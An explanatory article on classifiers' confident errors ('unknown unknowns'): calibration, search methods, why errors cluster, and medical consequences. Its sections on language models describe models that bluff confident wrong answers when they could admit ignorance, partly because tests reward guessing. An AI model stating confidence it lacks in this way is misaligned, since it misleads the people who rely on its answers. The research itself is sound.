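# Unknown unknowns in classifiers: finding confident errors by coverage, greedy search and bandits

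## What an unknown unknown is and what it takes to find one

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is an input that a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. With each answer it usually gives a confidence between 0 and 1, which users read as the chance that the answer is right. They accept the confident answers and check only the doubtful ones by hand, so they miss the unknown unknowns.

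Computer scientists have studied the search for such errors as its own problem since about 2011. Checking an answer means getting the true label from somebody, which takes time and usually money, so a searcher has to pick a few answers to check out of thousands that all look equally safe. The searcher also has to decide what counts as a good set of errors to find, because a user learns less from ten near-copies of one mistake than from three mistakes of different kinds. Researchers disagree about how a search should account for this.

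### Confidence and its threshold

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, write $M$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $M(x)$ for the label that the classifier assigns to it, $y_x$ for the true label and $c_{M,x}$ for the confidence. In a neural network the confidence comes from simple arithmetic, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence:

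$$c_{M,x} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the answer is "cat" with a confidence of 0.88. With two classes, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, since it is the larger of two numbers that add up to 1. The formula compares the classes only with each other, so the classifier must label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, and its confidence may be 0.99.

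An error is "confident" if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, $\tau$, so an input is an unknown unknown if $M(x) \neq y_x$ and $c_{M,x} > \tau$. An input with confidence at or below $\tau$ is a known unknown, because the low confidence is advance warning of a possible error. With $\tau$ at 0.65, four predictions by a cat-and-dog classifier might look like this.

| True content | Answer | Confidence | What it is |
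|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 0.96 | right and confident; the user accepts it |
| cat | cat | 0.55 | right but doubtful: a known unknown, and the check changes nothing |
| dog | cat | 0.58 | wrong and doubtful: a known unknown, and the check catches the error |
| dog | cat | 0.94 | wrong and confident: an unknown unknown, which nobody checks |

The meaning of "known unknown" varies slightly between papers. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses it only for uncertain answers that are wrong. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) applies it to any example on which a model is unsure of the right class. The broader definition is more practical, because nobody can tell which uncertain answers are wrong before checking them.

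Engineers and officers in American defence procurement were using the phrase "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made it famous at a press briefing in 2002. Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, describes a two-by-two table of knowns and unknowns that summarises a 1993 paper on ignorance by the philosopher Ann Kerwin. In 2011 Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost applied the phrase to predictive models in *Beat the Machine*, which opens with Rumsfeld's words. They were motivated by the case of a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it, and they proposed paying people for pages that fooled the system.

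The term has a narrower meaning for classifiers than it had for Rumsfeld, who meant questions that nobody has thought to ask. A classifier's unknown unknown is a confident wrong answer to an ordinary question, such as whether an image shows a cat or a dog. A person could often correct it at a glance, but nothing indicates that this answer needs checking.

Whether users are right to read the confidence as a chance of being correct depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Guo and colleagues give a small example: if a network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 of them should be right. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

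$$P\big(M(x) = y_x \mid c_{M,x} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Real classifiers often don't meet this standard. On one standard set of images, Guo and colleagues found that an older five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a newer 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Nine years later, in *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) still describe neural networks as often miscalibrated.

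Better calibration would not eliminate unknown unknowns. In the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 20 are wrong, and at a threshold of 0.65 all 20 are unknown unknowns. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that errors at the stated rate are to be expected. Calibration is also an average, and Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, stress how much an average can hide. Suppose 50 of the 100 inputs are daylight photographs, all labelled correctly, and 50 are night photographs, of which 30 are labelled correctly. The classifier is perfectly calibrated at 0.8 but wrong on two in five night photographs. Such a group of similar inputs, on which a classifier is repeatedly confident and wrong, is called a blind spot.

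The threshold $\tau$ is a convention. Lakkaraju and colleagues set it at 0.65, and *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) gives that as the typical value for problems with two classes. The lowest possible confidence in a two-class prediction is 0.5, so an "unknown unknown" in this literature may be an error made with a confidence of 0.66, which few people would call high. Cenacchi and colleagues use 0.90 instead. Raising $\tau$ from 0.65 to 0.90 turns every error in between into a known unknown without changing any prediction, so two counts of unknown unknowns are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

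### The search problem

Bansal and Weld consider someone who uses a ready-made classifier over the internet. This user sends an input and gets back a label and a confidence, but can't see the model's inner workings (it is a "black box") or its training data, $D_{train}$. The user's own inputs probably differ from that data, which is a good reason to worry. Lakkaraju and colleagues make the same assumptions for hospitals and courts, where the people who act on a prediction often have no access to the model's details either.

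The search covers one critical class, the predicted class for which a wrong answer is damaging. For the advertisers this class is "benign", because wrongly flagging a harmless page does them little damage, while passing a hateful page puts their brand next to hate speech. The search pool, $D_{test}$, is the set of unlabelled inputs that the classifier has assigned to the critical class with confidence above $\tau$. Bansal and Weld call the critical class "positive", so in their terms every unknown unknown in the pool is a false positive. Attenberg and colleagues count hate speech as the positive class, so they call the same kind of error a false negative.

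An oracle is the person or process that supplies an input's true label on request. Some applications don't need one. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a bank eventually hears about a fraudulent card payment from the customer, whereas a firm that mistakes a page of hate speech for benign content usually never finds out. When errors don't come to light on their own, someone has to pay for labels, and the query budget $B$ is the largest number of labels the searcher may request.

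Let $Q$ be the set of inputs that the searcher has queried and $y_Q$ their true labels. The unknown unknowns found so far are then

$$S = \{\, q \in Q : M(q) \neq y_q \text{ and } c_{M,q} > \tau \,\}.$$

A utility $U_M(Q, y_Q)$ is a number that expresses how valuable the queries and their answers are. The task is to find the query set with the highest utility that the budget allows:

$$Q^* = \underset{Q \subset D_{test},\ |Q| \le B}{\arg\max}\ U_M(Q, y_Q)$$

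Nobody can solve this problem directly. Maurer and Bennette, for example, ran searches with 100 queries on samples of 1,000 test inputs, and there are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 items from 1,000. The main obstacle, though, is that the utility depends on the labels $y_Q$, which the searcher learns only by querying them, so the value of a query set is unknown until the queries have been used.

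The searcher makes queries one at a time and uses each answer to choose the next. A confident error in one photograph raises the estimated chance of errors in similar photographs, and a run of correct classifications lowers it. This works only if confident errors resemble one another in ways the searcher can measure. Lakkaraju and colleagues state this as an assumption and concede that without it no method could beat blind search.

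The formula leaves the choice of utility open, and Bansal and Weld say that it should depend on how the discovered errors will be used. An attacker wants errors to exploit, while a manager who combines a classifier with human staff wants to know which cases to hand over. Bansal and Weld consider a user who wants to understand where a purchased classifier fails. The simplest utility gives one point for each unknown unknown, which makes $U_M$ equal to the size of $S$, but such a user may well want a utility that distinguishes between equally large sets of errors.

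### Why familiar methods do not solve it

Active learning is a large body of machine learning methods for making good use of a labelling budget. Its standard technique is uncertainty sampling, in which people label the inputs on which the model is least certain. Attenberg and colleagues observe that many of the better-known alternatives are much the same, and that for finding unknown unknowns all of them "look exactly where we don't want to look". They find known unknowns. Users of active learning label examples to retrain a model, and near misses are useful for that, but here the model is fixed and belongs to somebody else.

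The searcher can still use a form of uncertainty sampling inside the search pool by querying points in order of rising confidence, starting just above $\tau$. Most of the experiments use this least-confident-first rule as a baseline. It reaches the most confident errors last, or never if the budget is small.

A search guided by doubt can miss many errors. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measured this in systems that look up documents before answering a question, a different kind of model from a classifier. The sign of doubt was disagreement among several answers that the system generated to the same question. No disagreement appeared in 42% of the wrong answers under one lookup method and 59% under another, so ranking by disagreement cannot pick out these errors. The share ranged from 8% on a clinical question set to 55% on one that required several steps of reasoning, so the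 pooled figures are a poor guide to any particular application.

Outlier detection selects inputs by how much they differ from the training data instead of by the model's confidence, on the reasonable guess that a model will do badly on unfamiliar material. Lakkaraju and colleagues grant that a classifier's unknown unknowns can be regarded as a group of outliers relative to its training data, but the searcher does not have $D_{train}$ to compare them with. When they gave the training data to two baselines that queried the inputs farthest from it, both still did worse than their own search, which did not use it.

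In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect poor results from methods that use a classifier's own confidence or internal features to recognise inputs from outside the training distribution, even when the training data is available. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane with a few cat-like features "cat". In one test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between internal features to pick out pictures of dogs as foreign. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the network's features for dogs and cats were very similar. Methods based on confidence and similar outputs also did poorly. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of ordinary images, they accepted,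 on average, more than 60% of the foreign ones.

Finding unusual inputs is also a different aim from finding errors. A classifier may label a blurred photograph of a cat correctly and still mislabel an ordinary-looking input.

Random sampling is free of these faults. It requires no training data and does not depend on the classifier's confidence, and Bennette and colleagues note that it gives sound estimates of overall measures such as accuracy. But it is slow when the errors that matter are rare. Attenberg and colleagues work this out for hate speech, which they put at less than 0.1% of web pages. If the figure is exactly 0.1%, 20,000 random pages would include 20 with hate speech and 19,980 benign ones. A classifier that is right on 95% of each kind would miss one hateful page and wrongly flag 999 benign ones. (The 2011 paper prints "95% error rate", evidently meaning accuracy.) A reviewer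 who reads all 20,000 pages would therefore find about a thousand minor errors and one serious one.

Sampling only from the pages that the classifier passed as benign hardly helps, since there are still 18,982 of them and, on average, just one is hateful. A reviewer who reads 20,000 random pages has about a 63% chance of finding at least one missed page, and would have to read about 60,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Attenberg and colleagues add that a reliable label often takes more than one reader per page, which multiplies the reading. A missed page may also be a known unknown, with a confidence below the threshold, so confident misses are rarer than these figures suggest. A large system still makes many of them, since at the same rates a filter that handles a billion pages passes 50,000 hateful ones as benign.

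## Why models are confidently wrong, and why the errors cluster

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a classifier that tells cats from dogs to show how unknown unknowns arise. In its training photographs, all the dogs are black and the cats are white or brown. The classifier could learn from nose shape, whiskers, eyes or colour. If it relies on colour alone, it will label white dogs "cat" with high confidence, so its errors will cluster among white dogs.

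### Where confident errors come from

The training data leaves out a subgroup, white dogs, and colour happens to separate the classes perfectly in that data, though it is a poor guide to species. Either problem might have been harmless alone. A classifier that had learned nose shape could have recognised white dogs without any in its training data, and if that data had included a few white dogs, the colour rule would have made errors in training. But training only reduces errors on the training examples, and the colour rule makes none there, so training does not move the classifier towards a better rule.

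The high confidence comes from the softmax. Suppose brightness $b$ runs from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by $4b$. The model then labels a light grey dog with $b = 0.5$ "cat" with confidence 0.88, and a pure white dog "cat" with confidence 0.98. The error becomes more confident as the dog's coat looks less like those of the training dogs.

A gap can also open after training. Lakkaraju and colleagues mention differences in time and place, and subtle changes in the definition of the task. The classifier computes its confidence from the input and its fixed parameters, neither of which indicates that the world has changed. If a harmless word becomes a slur, a hate-speech filter trained the year before will still pass it with the same confidence.

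Some classifiers are too simple for their task, however good the data. A classifier that can only draw a straight line between two classes will make errors if one class fills a circle and the other surrounds it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". It uses only the words "out of", so it gives the same prediction for both sentences, and if they are equally common it is wrong at least half the time. If "his" follows 90% of the occurrences of "out of" in its training text, the model will predict "his" with a probability of 0.9 in both sentences, so its confident errors will all fall on the sentences about women.

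Even a powerful classifier fails if its features omit the information needed to tell the classes apart. If every photograph shows only a patch of fur, a white dog and a white cat can produce the same image, and any classifier must give both the same answer with the same confidence. If 95% of white patches come from cats, a perfectly calibrated classifier will answer "cat" with 0.95 confidence and be wrong about every white dog. More photographs of the same kind won't help. Kalai and colleagues describe a milder case. The language model DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials. Such models receive text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which obscures the spelling. The spelling was still recoverable, since a related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly.

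Training data can also be wrong. A model fitted to text that repeats a popular myth is likely to repeat it too.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, eventually rises rather than falls as inputs move far from the training data. A ReLU network is built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input, $f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$.

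Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the highest score, for class $k$, and the score for any other class $l$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The confidence is

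$$c_{M,\alpha x} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha \langle v_k - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_k}}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence approaches 1. With two classes, equal constants and a gap of $0.2\alpha$, it is 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.998 at $\alpha = 30$. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same $v$ in a region, and it holds for almost every starting input.

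Temperature scaling, a standard repair for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. It can't prevent overconfidence far from the training data, because the gap between the scores still grows without limit, only more slowly. Radial basis function networks, an older design, avoid this problem. Their scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, so far from those examples all the scores approach zero and the confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

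The theorem does not strictly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. They trained a network on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then scaled up images of random noise until its confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. The network's average confidence was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, compared with 0.95 on its own test images.

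As a remedy, they added noise images to the training data and penalised confidence on them, including on the most confidently classified variation they could find near each one. Average confidence on house numbers dropped to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training images, it was still 0.76. The theorem also holds for the retrained network, though the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

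Another group did much the same at the time, using existing image collections instead of noise. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) presents the theorem and the noise-based training, which is followed by a confidence threshold to reject foreign inputs. These methods lower confidence on inputs that resemble the added images, but they don't remove the cause of the overconfidence. The 2025 tests by Li and colleagues showed that confidence remains a poor way to recognise foreign images. A picture of a white dog is even harder to catch because it is an ordinary photograph.

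### What a guided search needs

If a model's confidence doesn't reveal its errors, a searcher has to learn from the errors already found. To do this, Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors are concentrated in certain parts of the feature space, and that the available features can distinguish the affected inputs from the others. They base the first assumption partly on what Attenberg and colleagues saw when people searched for errors by hand.

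Without concentration, a clever search has nothing to work with. Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 100 errors, scattered at random. Whatever answers the searcher has already had, every remaining input is equally likely to be an error, so it makes no difference which one comes next. With $m$ errors among $N$ inputs and a budget of $B$ queries, every rule finds on average

$$B \cdot \frac{m}{N}$$

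errors, which is 10 for 100 queries. If the 100 errors are all white dogs, on the other hand, the first few discoveries point to the rest.

The errors cluster only if the searcher's features record something that sets white dogs apart. If the features are file size and time of day, the errors are still all white dogs, but they look randomly scattered to the searcher, and the average is 10 again. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), by which all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better on a particular problem only by exploiting that problem's structure.

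This argument holds only if confidence, which is itself a feature, doesn't help predict which answers in the pool are wrong. If 30% of answers at confidence 0.7 are wrong but only 5% of those at 0.95, checking the least confident answers first finds errors faster than blind search, even when the errors have nothing else in common. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that confidence is typically uninformative for unknown unknowns, but this needs checking for each classifier.

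Most of the causes above produce clusters. A missing subgroup, an accidental feature or an overly simple model leads to errors on inputs that share a trait, and the searcher can find them if some feature records that trait. The classifier may have had the same feature and ignored it, as with the white dog's nose. The patches of fur are an exception. The searcher could learn that white patches are worth checking, but only one in 20 of them is an error and nothing distinguishes it from the other 19.

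### Confident errors in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax to assign a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can therefore analyze its answers to short factual questions in much the same way as a classifier's predictions. They call a false answer a hallucination, whether or not the model was confident.

Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination follows from errors in classification. A language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. A model that seldom generated falsehoods would therefore be a good classifier. They use this to prove that the rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, if the model is roughly calibrated and the questions have many plausible wrong answers. No classifier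 can do well on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless they were in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it guesses because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so any guess has a better expected score than none. They propose telling the model a threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

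$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs three points, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average.

This account explains bluffing better than it explains real certainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Each reply looked confident, but repeating the question showed that the model was guessing.

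Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that were not caused by a lack of knowledge. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on every repeated attempt, then asked each one again with extra text before it. The text was either a child's request for help with a school project or a description of two students, Alice and Bob, with deliberate typos. When the model now answered wrongly, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. They set the cut-off for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain.

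The story of Alice and Bob comes close to encouraging mistakes, since Bob is the weaker student and only needs to pass. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 56 more realistic prompts, and raters found a sample of them neutral. It counted a model as having the knowledge to answer a question if the model answered correctly six times out of six. With a selection of these prompts, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still got 4% to 11% of such questions wrong. Even an instruction to be accurate led one model to change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models, question sets and measures, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations made despite having the knowledge were highly certain. Multiplying the two upper figures suggests that highly certain errors occurred on at most roughly 5% of the questions a model could answer.

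In one condition of the earlier study, the cut-off for "highly certain" was a probability of only 0.5. First-token probability can also mislead. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that should answer "Adam Smith" but writes "Adam Levine". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't measure the model's confidence in the full name. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares whole answers. In *HACK*, it tended to give a lower share of highly certain errors than first-token probability did for models without assistant training. For one of them, Mistral-7B, the share on one question set was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy.

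Much of the excess confidence seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on some 22,000 factual questions, before and after post-training. Wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. Correct answers at that level also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is more informative. Calculated from the paper's counts, that share rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of such answers, a standard the models met only before post-training.

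Huang and colleagues' explanation resembles the argument about ReLU networks. Post-training often uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The standard method rewards widening the gap between their scores without limit, even when the model has no knowledge to support the preferred answer. When Huang and colleagues capped the gap, confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

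### Leading models in 2026

Those experiments used fairly small open models. Studies of the leading commercial models in 2026 often use the confidence stated in a model's answer, which need not match the model's internal probabilities. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies on 41 invented finance and insurance questions, to be answered from folders of documents. Stated confidence was 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of the wrong answers. After regrading, the figure was about half, so the grading matters a great deal on a test this small. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others, found that stated confidence was usually lower for hallucinated answers than for correct ones but often still high.

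A model's confidence can be far too high and still help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It solved far fewer than it predicted, but it had tended to give higher chances to the ones it solved. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model states 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. In the paper's simulation of a well-calibrated model with typical ranking ability, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones.

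Yona and colleagues argue that newer models make fewer factual errors mainly because they know more, and much less because they are better at recognising what they don't know. The December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, partly support this. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right, so models can be much more cautious. However, a low rate doesn't show that a model judges its own knowledge well, because a model that often declines to answer can also have one. The small model LFM3-1.7B, for example, had a rate of 8%.

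Evidence suggests that language models' confident errors also follow patterns. In *The Alignment Paradox*, they were most common for people and things whose Wikipedia pages have few readers, and 68% of them came back identically when the researchers sampled ten new answers. In *HACK*, highly certain errors recurred across different prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did, with an overlap of 26% against 5% for one Llama model. Recurrence shows that an error is stable, but not that similar questions fail together. The link to low readership is more useful for a guided search, because a searcher can look up a page's readership before paying for a label. But different models in *HACK* erred on largely different questions, even when both had the knowledge, so one model's errors are a poor guide to another's.

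## What confident errors cost in medicine and criminal justice

Lakkaraju and colleagues, like Bansal and Weld, give medicine and criminal justice as reasons to search for confident errors, but both groups tested their searches only on film reviews, plot summaries, product reviews and photographs of cats and dogs. Evidence of actual harm has to come from other work on diagnostic models, bail records and police use of face recognition, and this evidence is good for medicine but patchy for criminal justice.

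### How confident errors get past review

Hospitals and other users often let a model handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans. The model handles 8,000 alone and is right on 98% of them, which leaves 160 errors that nobody checks. A doctor reads the other 2,000. If the model would have been right on 80% of those, the doctor has a chance to prevent the 400 errors it would have made.

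A perfect doctor would cut the total from 560 errors to 160. Hiring more doctors can't reduce it further, because they never see the scans with the remaining errors. The hospital can raise the confidence threshold, but then the doctors have more scans to read. The model may also have a blind spot that the 98% average doesn't show. If 120 of the 160 errors fall on 300 patients with an unusual form of the disease, the model is wrong about 40% of those patients and only 0.5% of the others.

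Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that AI assistance could lead pathologists to make clinically important errors, and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI scans: gliomas, which are malignant and need urgent treatment, and meningiomas, which doctors usually treat less aggressively. The network correctly classified 431 of 450 test patients, and its confidence was well calibrated. If a hospital had sent a doctor every case with a confidence below 0.9, the doctor would have seen 15 patients and could have caught 4 of the 19 errors. The network made the other 15 errors with a confidence above 0.9. In 16 of the 19 errors, it mistook a glioma for a meningioma,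 which could delay urgent treatment.

The network was confident about nearly everyone, so most of its errors were inevitably confident too. When its confidence was above 0.9, it was right 96.6% of the time, about what a calibrated model should achieve. Clinicians who reviewed some of the errors found atypical tumours in several scans and no obvious explanation in others, though they knew the network's answers during the review.

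A stricter rule requires more human review and still lets errors through. In *Two-Stage Probabilistic Classification of Sperm Identity and Morphology* (2026), a threshold of 0.80 sent 973 images, a third of the total, to a person. The model misclassified 125 of the 1,974 images it kept, or about one in 16.

Sometimes a confidence threshold works. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* (2026) describes a model that sorts bone X-rays into normal, benign and malignant. Its developers looked at the most confident errors in each class and found none with a confidence above 0.78, so sending every case below 0.80 to a doctor would have caught them all. They examined only the best-performing test split from each of three training runs, which probably makes the model look better than it is. At the usual research threshold of 0.65, many of these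 errors would still count as unknown unknowns.

Software that clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist provides evidence on a far larger scale. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies of such systems. A cleared film is much like a confident answer, since no doctor looks at it. The two largest studies show that accuracy on cleared films reveals little when disease is rare.

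| | Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | General population, India |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 1,309,443 | 1,012,851 |
| Cleared as normal | about 936,000 | about 1,011,000 |
| Abnormal films among those cleared | 749 | 1,011 |
| Share of cleared films that were normal | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Share of all abnormal films that the software missed | 3.8% | 33% |

In both studies the software was right about 99.9% of the films it cleared, but in India it missed a third of the abnormal ones. Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed these counts from published rates and rated both studies at high risk of bias. They still consider such systems ready for clinical use. Across the studies, the software caught a median of 97.8% of abnormal films, and radiologists who read mostly normal films also miss some abnormal ones.

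### Subgroups that nobody labelled

A hospital can't see that a model fails on a particular group of patients if nobody has recorded who belongs to that group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification. A class such as "lung cancer" includes several kinds of tumour that look different. If the data records only the class, the average score depends mostly on the common kinds, so a model can score well while doing badly on a rare one. The paper points out that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones.

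Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases the model had missed showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as with or without a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflects patients doctors had already diagnosed and treated. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax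 can kill.

The same paper tested a hip fracture model with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle. About 4 of the 12 fractures it missed were subtle, so 6% of the fractures accounted for about a third of the misses. This share is rough because the numbers are small, but subtle fractures are also the ones a doctor would most want help with.

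Neither result shows how many of the missed cases were confident errors, since the researchers did not report the models' confidence in them. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence of the models' confidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. They trained new pneumothorax models on two public collections and found that the softmax output for "pneumothorax" was consistently higher on X-rays with a chest drain, whether or not the patient had the condition. A drain therefore raises the risk of a false alarm, and its absence tends to make the model more confident when it answers "no".

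Olesen and colleagues also used the drains to explain why earlier researchers had found that such models performed differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. Some of those researchers had suspected anatomy. In one of the collections, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When Olesen and colleagues built a test set in which drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. A hospital that compared only men with women would have noticed the difference without learning its cause.

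They found what looks like a similar shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They used slice discovery, which groups similar images and picks out the groups where a model does worst. Of the films without atelectasis that they checked, 95% in the worst group showed ECG cables, compared with 10% in the best group. The model seems to have treated the cables as a sign of disease. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled the cables themselves and checked only 100 films per group.

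More recent work suggests that the problem persists and that the groups hospitals record are often the wrong ones to check. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025), models that classified small patches of mammograms were more likely to miss abnormalities that showed architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern. This held after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age, and neither race nor density was significantly linked to misses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to failures caused by properties of the image signal itself. Clinical records don't contain these properties, so searching by age, sex or hospital would not find the failures.

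### Language models on medical questions

Doctors and patients now ask language models medical questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, answering 91.1% of questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident.

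Boie and colleagues measured calibration by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 4 percentage points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A single calibration figure for medicine would hide this difference. They also argue that a gap of 10 points means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, which does not follow. A model that states 60% confidence for every answer and is right half the time has a gap of 10 points but no highly confident answers.

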